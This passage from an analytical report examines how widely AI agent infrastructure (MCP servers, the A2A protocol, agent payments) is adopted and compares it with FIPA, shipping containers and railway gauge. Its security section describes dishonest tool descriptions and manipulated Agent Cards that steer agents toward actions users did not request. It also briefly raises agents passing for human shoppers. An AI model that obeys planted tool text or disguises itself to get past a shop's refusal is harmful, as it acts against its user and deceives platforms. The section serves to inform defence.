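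Project settings also give evidence of use. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found 78,302 likely MCP servers, and 9,200 entries naming a server in the settings of public software projects. Even if every entry named a different server, 88% of the servers would not appear in any project's settings. The search covered only 12 standard file locations in public projects, so it missed company settings and those that people keep on their own computers. Still, the result is consistent with most published servers having few users.

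| Trace | Number | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace listings | 368,754 | How many point to the same server |
| Distinct servers with public code | 124,267 | Whether anyone has installed them |
| Downloads in February 2026 | 14 million | Whether an agent called a tool |
| Entries in public project settings | 9,200 | Whether the project still uses the server |

In June 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues found 148,919 GitHub repositories that involve MCP. Only 33,319 remained after they removed empty, inactive and apparently experimental ones. To be kept, a project needed at least three stars, three contributors or 50 recorded changes. The number of new projects peaked in March 2026. The filter may explain some of the later decline, because a project created in May had only a few weeks to reach any of these thresholds.

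Anthropic reported 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and 10,000 active servers within the protocol's first year, according to Chidambaram and colleagues. These figures don't count completed work either. Even a successful tool call may accomplish nothing, as the Qwen3-VL experiment showed. To measure what the infrastructure adds, a company would have to record which jobs its agents finished, whether the results were right, and which of those jobs the agents could have finished without the tools.

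### Infrastructure that models wrote

Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. The signs included settings files for coding agents and changes that credited an agent as an author. The true shares are probably higher, because many developers don't label AI help. The true increase could be smaller if labeling has also become more common.

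Under the freeze test's rule, these published servers count as infrastructure, but many might not exist if coding models had stopped improving in early 2025. So better models speed up infrastructure growth, and a simple comparison of the two over time would miss this effect.

The public count could also fall while agents become more capable. Stein points out that an agent that can write a reliable tool whenever it needs one has no reason to publish it. Monitoring public servers would then reveal less and less about what agents can do.

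### How far A2A has spread

In April, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organizations support A2A, up from about 50 a year earlier. They include Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. The foundation reports production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but not how many companies use A2A or how many tasks their agents delegate. In August, A2A Protocol still gave the figure as "over 150."

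Membership of the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, is an even looser measure. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation says it has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 since December 2025. A company can join to follow or influence the standards without running any agents.

In a November picture caption, Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A. The caption doesn't identify the firms or define "use", and even if the 22 were a random sample of AI firms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 45%. This figure doesn't contradict the count of 150 supporters, because an organization can support a standard without using it. That count also comes without a total number of companies, so it can't show what share has adopted A2A.

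Public Agent Cards give a more direct count. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) reports finding 310 cards in a search of 36.1 million internet domains, or about one for every 116,000. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a directory page, lists 421 providers that publish a card, but only 258 of their cards pass all the directory's structural checks for A2A 1.0. Common faults include a missing protocol version and a list where the specification requires a different structure. Another 36 providers keep the card at an old address where a current client wouldn't look for it.

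These counts miss agents that companies use only internally or share only with chosen partners, such as Eon's specialists. A2A could be common inside companies but rare on the open web. But the patchwork AGI argument and the hope of buying data from strangers both depend on agents that outsiders can find, and there seem to be only hundreds of those.

Some of them resemble the seller in the financial analysis. Sirenic, which the directory lists, charges per call for company records from official French and European registers. Others sell file conversions or blockchain data through x402, in one case at prices starting from a tenth of a cent. The pieces needed for small purchases between agents therefore exist, even if few agents use them.

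Advertising shows that a large saving isn't always enough to spread a standard. In *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*, Rijo (2026) reports that Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that building custom connections for ad deals takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate, but it fits the M + N arithmetic, since five to seven connections at 50 days each would take 250 to 350 days.

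Even so, Schlosser says that neither of the industry's two rival agent protocols runs at scale. Supporting both might take 100 days, still far less than building custom connections. Companies are more likely holding back because a protocol saves nothing until the companies on the other side adopt it too, and each company has a reason to wait and see which protocol wins.

### Payment tools and payment volumes

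Stein found that the number of MCP servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the newer servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is hard to reverse. Most action tools support work with moderate consequences, but finance had more action tools than Stein expected from that pattern. These are counts of what developers have published, regardless of how much it is used.

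The value of completed payments would be a better measure. x402 payments settle on a blockchain, so outsiders can add them up, but the raw total also includes developers' tests and sellers' payments to themselves. Sellers can distort this total as cheaply as they can distort the Bazaar's rankings, because Coinbase's fee doesn't depend on the amount paid. A seller that paid itself $10 two thousand times in a month would add $20,000 to the total for $1 in fees.

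An analyst could remove payments that soon return to the buyer and accounts that deal only with each other. Neither filter would catch a seller that spread its money across many new accounts and used them to buy from itself. Counting buyers that return to the same seller over several months would help, because the seller would have to keep faking purchases for longer. The count would still omit card purchases, and it wouldn't show whether the agents got what they paid for.

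### Attacks through registries and tool descriptions

Connecting agents to more outside services can also expose them to more dishonest operators. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six public registries. Four of the registries only link to code hosted elsewhere. They may keep listing a server after its owner has deleted or renamed the account behind it, and someone else can sometimes take over the old name. Li and Gao also found setup examples that exposed server owners' passwords or similar credentials, which would let an attacker alter a legitimate server.

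In these four registries, their scanner found 833 servers with exploitable programming flaws and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. Dividing 833 by 67,057 would understate the share of servers with flaws, because the total includes servers from two registries that the scan didn't cover.

Eighteen is a small number, but a harmful description can be dangerous even when the server's code is clean. The model relies on the description, so a dishonest developer can write one that steers it toward something the user didn't ask for, and a scanner that examines only code will miss this. Li and Gao tested four popular applications and found that they didn't independently check the model's choice of tool before running it. By default, the applications ask the user to approve each call, but users can turn that off.

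These tests used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may be harder to fool. In the simulated restaurant market, nearly all the manipulation that worked on GPT-4o failed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models may therefore make it safer to connect to unknown parties, even if registries check no more than they do now.

The risk also grows with the number of connections. Suppose one server in a hundred is harmful. An agent that connects to five servers at random has about a 5% chance of connecting to at least one harmful server, but with 50 servers the chance is about 40%. A shared protocol makes the extra 45 connections easier to add but doesn't make them safer.

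Having many similar tools could help here. Tang and colleagues ran an automated security check on 66,912 tools and got alerts for 1.6% of them, mostly for failing to check input properly. These alerts flag possible faults that have not been confirmed. In each of the ten groups they examined closely, some tools had alerts and others had none. A registry that published such results could direct agents to a tool that does the same job with fewer alerts.

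Agent Cards have similar weaknesses because the seller writes the card that helps determine whether it gets the work. *We Have All the Cards* describes ten kinds of manipulation, including cards that overstate what an agent can do and cards designed to win selection unfairly. It also presents a tool that checks cards before an agent relies on them. In tests with attacks planted in real cards, the tool's best version caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards.

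The checker would work well as a first filter, but not as a final judgment. If 100 of 10,000 cards were malicious, it would catch 97 of them and also flag about 168 honest ones. Nearly two-thirds of its alerts would be false, so someone would have to review them or accept losing some honest sellers.

### Platforms that keep agents out

The companies that run some of the most useful services don't want outside agents using them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon objected that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and didn't identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer needs only the customer's permission. A federal judge sided with Amazon in a preliminary ruling in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

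The dispute is about the shop's permission, which the payment protocols don't supply. An AP2 mandate can prove that a customer approved a purchase, but it doesn't oblige the shop to accept the customer's agent. A signed identity, such as the one in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, lets a shop admit agents it trusts. It also makes agents easier to recognize and turn away, which is a reason not to use a signed identity for an agent that shops are likely to refuse.

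Shops have some legitimate concerns about agents, such as fraud and mistaken orders, as well as commercial ones. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may skip the advertisements and suggestions that a person would see, and a platform with its own shopping assistant has little reason to help a rival's assistant.

The growth of browser tools makes such disputes more likely. An agent can connect through a shop's MCP server only if the shop has built one, but an agent with a browser can use the shop's website uninvited. A stronger model would be better at using the site, and perhaps at passing for a human customer, but it would have no more right to use it.

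Exclusion can also make an agent's answers wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a user asks for the lowest price among ten shops and the largest shop blocks the agent. The agent can compare the other nine perfectly and still recommend the wrong shop. Unless it mentions the missing shop, the user will have no reason to look there.

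## Historical comparisons: earlier agent standards and earlier infrastructure

Decades before language models existed, researchers wrote standards for programs to find, query and assign work to one another. Those standards were little used on the open web. Standard shipping containers, by contrast, transformed freight. Such cases give some idea of what happens when connections improve faster than the things they connect, which is half of the freeze test.

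### Agent standards before language models

In 1980, the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, which divides work through bidding. A manager program announces a task, other programs bid or decline, and the manager accepts one bid and rejects the rest. According to Wikipedia's *Contract Net Protocol*, the winner reports its result, or cancels if it can't finish. The agents that hired one another in the Diagon market followed much the same steps. *LAP* (2026) names the protocol as an ancestor of A2A's task states.

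The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US military research program in the early 1990s. Each KQML message has a performative, a verb such as `ask-if` or `tell` that identifies what the sender is doing. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018) explain that the agents must also share an ontology, a formal specification of the terms they use. Without one, a program could receive a well-formed question about revenue but be unable to interpret the term "revenue".

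The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, tried to create a full set of standards. Its message language resembled KQML, and its directory served the same purpose as today's registries. In the FIPA (2000) version, agents register their services with the directory, and a sample agent searches it for a meeting scheduler. FIPA called the directory a "trusted, benign custodian" but didn't guarantee that its entries were accurate, a weakness the official MCP registry shares.

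IBM, Microsoft and other companies launched UDDI, a directory for ordinary web services, in 2000. Its entries identified a business, the kind of service it offered and how a program could call that service. IBM, Microsoft and SAP closed their public UDDI registry in 2006.

In 2001, Tim Berners-Lee and colleagues proposed the Semantic Web, in which site owners would label the facts on their pages in a machine-readable form. A personal agent could then combine facts from several sites to book a medical appointment. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2006 Berners-Lee and colleagues called the idea largely unrealized.

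### One request in two formats

An example from FIPA asks a seller for an offer on 50 boxes of plums. With the agents renamed, it looks like this:

```lisp
(cfp
  :sender buyer
  :receiver seller
  :content
    ((action seller (sell plum 50))
      true)
  :ontology fruit-market)
```

The performative `cfp` stands for "call for proposals", and `true` means that the buyer sets no conditions. In A2A, the same request could be:

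```json
{
  "message": {
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "parts": [{ "text": "What would you charge for 50 boxes of plums?" }]
  }
}
```

The FIPA message doesn't include the word "boxes", so the `fruit-market` ontology has to establish that 50 means boxes and not kilograms. Both agents' developers must have built that ontology into their software beforehand. The A2A message needs no ontology because the seller's model can read the sentence.

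| What the seller must know | FIPA message | A2A message |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer wants an offer, not a delivery | Stated by `cfp` | Inferred from the question |
| The 50 refers to boxes | Defined in the ontology | Written in the sentence |
| How large a box is | Defined in the ontology, if its authors thought of it | Guessed, or settled by asking |

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that both generations of agent protocols standardize the format of messages but not what their contents mean. FIPA messages at least had a field for specifying that meaning. A2A leaves the interpretation to the model, so a seller's agent could return Acme's revenue under the wrong accounting rule.

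### Why few people used the early standards

Petrova and colleagues blame the agents more than the network. Agents couldn't reason well enough to make applications that people wanted, so companies had little reason to adopt complicated standards. FIPA's sample dialogue shows how little the agents could interpret. An agent asks the directory to delete its entry but labels the message `propose` instead of `request`. The directory doesn't recognize `propose`, so it replies `not-understood`, even though the instruction to delete the entry is clear. A language model would probably have inferred what the sender wanted.

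Agentcities, a trial network of FIPA agents, had a related problem. Its agents followed the standards, but their developers still had to make separate agreements before the agents could work together. UDDI's history also fits this explanation. Programmers kept connecting applications to web services without the registry, by reading the documentation and writing the code themselves. Programs of the time couldn't interpret an unfamiliar service the way people could.

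The standards were also awkward to use. A website usually handles each request separately, but FIPA agents held long conversations that both sides had to remember. MCP's maintainers removed a similar burden when they dropped sessions. FIPA also defined its messages in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions, which *LAP* describes as impractical to implement and verify. Labrou, Finin and Peng complained at the time that debate over such definitions had crowded out practical issues.

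Incentives were also an obstacle, especially for the Semantic Web. Labeling a site's data cost its owner money and mostly benefited other people's software. Yet by 2016, more than 31% of web pages carried labels from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines use to improve how they display results. Site owners labeled their data once it benefited them, without waiting for more intelligent agents.

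The two explanations overlap, because weak agents gave people few reasons to adopt anything, but they differ on whether better infrastructure could have helped without better models. If interpretation was the main obstacle, better infrastructure alone would have added almost nothing to what the agents of 2000 could do, and similar standards would become valuable once models could read ordinary language, as the multiplicative reading predicts. If incentives and tooling were the main obstacle, better models alone wouldn't have filled the directories, and a simpler standard with paying users might have succeeded even with weak agents.

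Schema.org suggests that the second explanation holds for narrow jobs, where everyone can agree on the terms in advance. Hiring an unfamiliar agent for an open-ended task seems to have needed the interpretive ability too. MCP's rapid spread doesn't show which explanation is right, because MCP had capable models, simple web tooling and large corporate backers from the start. A2A has had all three as well, yet public Agent Cards are still rare, so better interpretation doesn't seem to be enough to create an open market of agents.

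### What containers did for trade

Before shipping containers, dockworkers loaded barrels, sacks and crates piece by piece, and ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port. A converted tanker carried the first 58 containers from Newark to Houston in 1956. An international standards body set the sizes in 1964 and the lifting and strength requirements in 1965, and international container services began in 1966.

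The time spent in port helps explain why the improvement was so large. If a voyage takes 30 days, 20 of them in port, a ship makes about 12 voyages a year. A ship twice as fast would save five days per voyage and make about 15. Port handling ten times as fast would save 18 days and allow about 30 voyages, and both improvements together would allow about 52. On these invented numbers, the comparative and multiplicative readings of the claim are both true, because ships spent most of their time in port. With 20 days at sea and 10 in port, the faster ship would have saved more time than the faster port handling.

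Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, measured how containerization affected trade among 157 countries from 1962 to 1990. They recorded when each country first handled containers at a port or rail terminal, and treated two countries as connected once both had done so. They then estimated the effect in two ways.

| Comparison | 22 industrialized countries | All 157 countries |
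|---|---|---|
| Connected pairs against pairs not yet connected | 1,240% more trade after 15 years | 900% more |
| Goods that fit in containers against goods that didn't, within connected pairs | 17.4% more trade within 5 years | 14.1% more, appearing after 10 to 15 years |

The first row probably includes growth that containers didn't cause. Across all 157 countries, trade between future adopters was already growing faster before they had containers. Among the industrialized countries, this earlier difference didn't appear in the main analysis but did appear in some variations of it. Bernhofen and colleagues therefore advise caution about the 1,240% figure and consider the second row more likely to be causal.

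The second row has the opposite weakness because its comparison leaves out any gain shared by goods that fit in containers and goods that didn't. New port equipment and rail links, for example, may have helped both. The full effect could therefore be well above 17.4%, but we can't tell from the study how far above.

Even a reliable estimate of the extra trade wouldn't show how much more the world produced, because a country can import more shirts and make fewer.

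As containers improved connections, ships also grew. Between 1965 and 1970–71, cargo handled per hour of dock labor in Britain and Europe rose from 1.7 to 30 tons, while the average ship more than doubled in size. Bigger ships became worth building because they spent less time in port. A standard format also removes less of the work for agents than for cranes, because an agent has to understand the message it receives, whereas a crane can lift a container regardless of its contents.

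### What a common railway gauge did for freight

The change of railroad gauge in the American South is closer to a freeze test. Gauge is the distance between the rails, and most Southern track was about three inches wider than track in the rest of the country. At the border, workers had to hoist each car and swap its wheels. Over 36 hours in 1886, crews narrowed 13,000 miles of Southern track. The trains were no more powerful afterward, but they could cross the border without stopping.

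Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, studied 52 freight routes from four Northern ports to 13 Southern cities, using data from three years before the change and four years after. He compared railroads with steamships, which had never needed to cross the break in gauge. He also compared short routes with long ones, because a fixed cost at the border is a larger share of the cost of a short trip.

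On the shortest quarter of routes, the railroads' share of freight rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter it fell from 23% to 19%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and prices hardly changed. Through 1890, the common gauge changed who carried the freight without measurably increasing the total amount shipped. This comparison would miss an equal increase on every route, though the short routes should have gained most.

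One possible reason is that the railroads and steamship lines belonged to a cartel that fixed prices and passed none of the savings on to customers. In an earlier draft, *The Ties that Bind* (2017), Gross simulated the same routes with competition and got freight rates about 10% lower and shipments about 9% higher. Four years may also have been too short for businesses to start shipping more.

The cartel may have made the conversion possible. A railroad deep in the South would have gained nothing by converting alone, because its neighbors' track would still have been wider. The cartel let its members agree on a date, and high prices let them recover the cost of converting. The advertising companies waiting to see which agent protocol wins have a similar problem but no similar way to solve it.

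Gross's results also show why adoption counts can mislead. On the shortest route, his estimates imply that rail traffic rose 50% while steamship traffic fell 30%, so counting only rail traffic would have overstated the growth in total traffic. Calls to MCP tools could likewise rise sharply because agents had switched from the command line, even if they completed no more tasks than before.

### Why gains can arrive years late

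The economic historian Paul David described a much longer delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. It took about another two decades for their share to reach half.

Steam-powered factories had one large engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-story buildings. Owners often waited to make this change until an old factory was due for replacement.

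*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how such a delay distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning its work around AI agents, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the statistics count the ten employees' hours but not the new way of working they created. If the same staff later produce $12 million, measured productivity rises by a third, partly as a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. The paper estimates that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would raise US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure.

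| Infrastructure | Start | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power in US factories | Early 1880s | Half of mechanical power by about 1920 |
| Shipping containers | 1956 | 80% of suitable British trade by about 1973 |
| Standard gauge in the US South | 1886 | Immediate, with freight still shifting to rail until about 1890 |
| FIPA's standards | 1996 | Never common on the open web |
| MCP | 2024 | Two years old |

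When container shipping was as old as MCP is now, it was a domestic American service with no purpose-built cranes. Low use after two years is therefore weak evidence about eventual use. But it is also consistent with failure, and anyone who expects disappointing figures at first can explain away any disappointing figure. Membership lists don't help much either. FIPA (2002) reported 56 members, the same number as in January 2000, and its standards were never widely adopted.

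The container data suggest a better measure for A2A, which is the share of suitable jobs that companies hand to outside agents. Bernhofen and colleagues calculated a similar share for Britain by dividing its container cargo by all its trade in goods that could have gone in containers. That share rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. A low but quickly rising share for A2A would look like containers in 1967, while a flat one would look more like FIPA.

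### Where the comparisons break down

AI models are improving quickly for reasons that have little to do with protocols, as the Remote Labor Index results suggest. Locomotives, by contrast, didn't become twice as capable during the gauge change, and ships grew larger partly because containers made larger ships worthwhile. If agent protocols face a delay as long as the container's ten years, a protocol designed for today's models would have to serve many later generations of models.

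Rapid progress could shorten the delay. Coding models already help write MCP servers, whereas ships couldn't build their own ports, and agents may be able to do some of the reorganizing that took factory owners decades. People would still have to change contracts, laws and responsibilities, which may not happen any faster than it did with electricity.

Better models could also make a common standard less valuable. The hoists that swapped wheels on railroad cars remained so slow and expensive that Southern railroads spent at least $1.2 million changing gauge to avoid using them. A model that writes a custom connector also lets incompatible systems work together, and each new model can do this more cheaply. If hoists had improved that quickly, the railroads might have kept both gauges.
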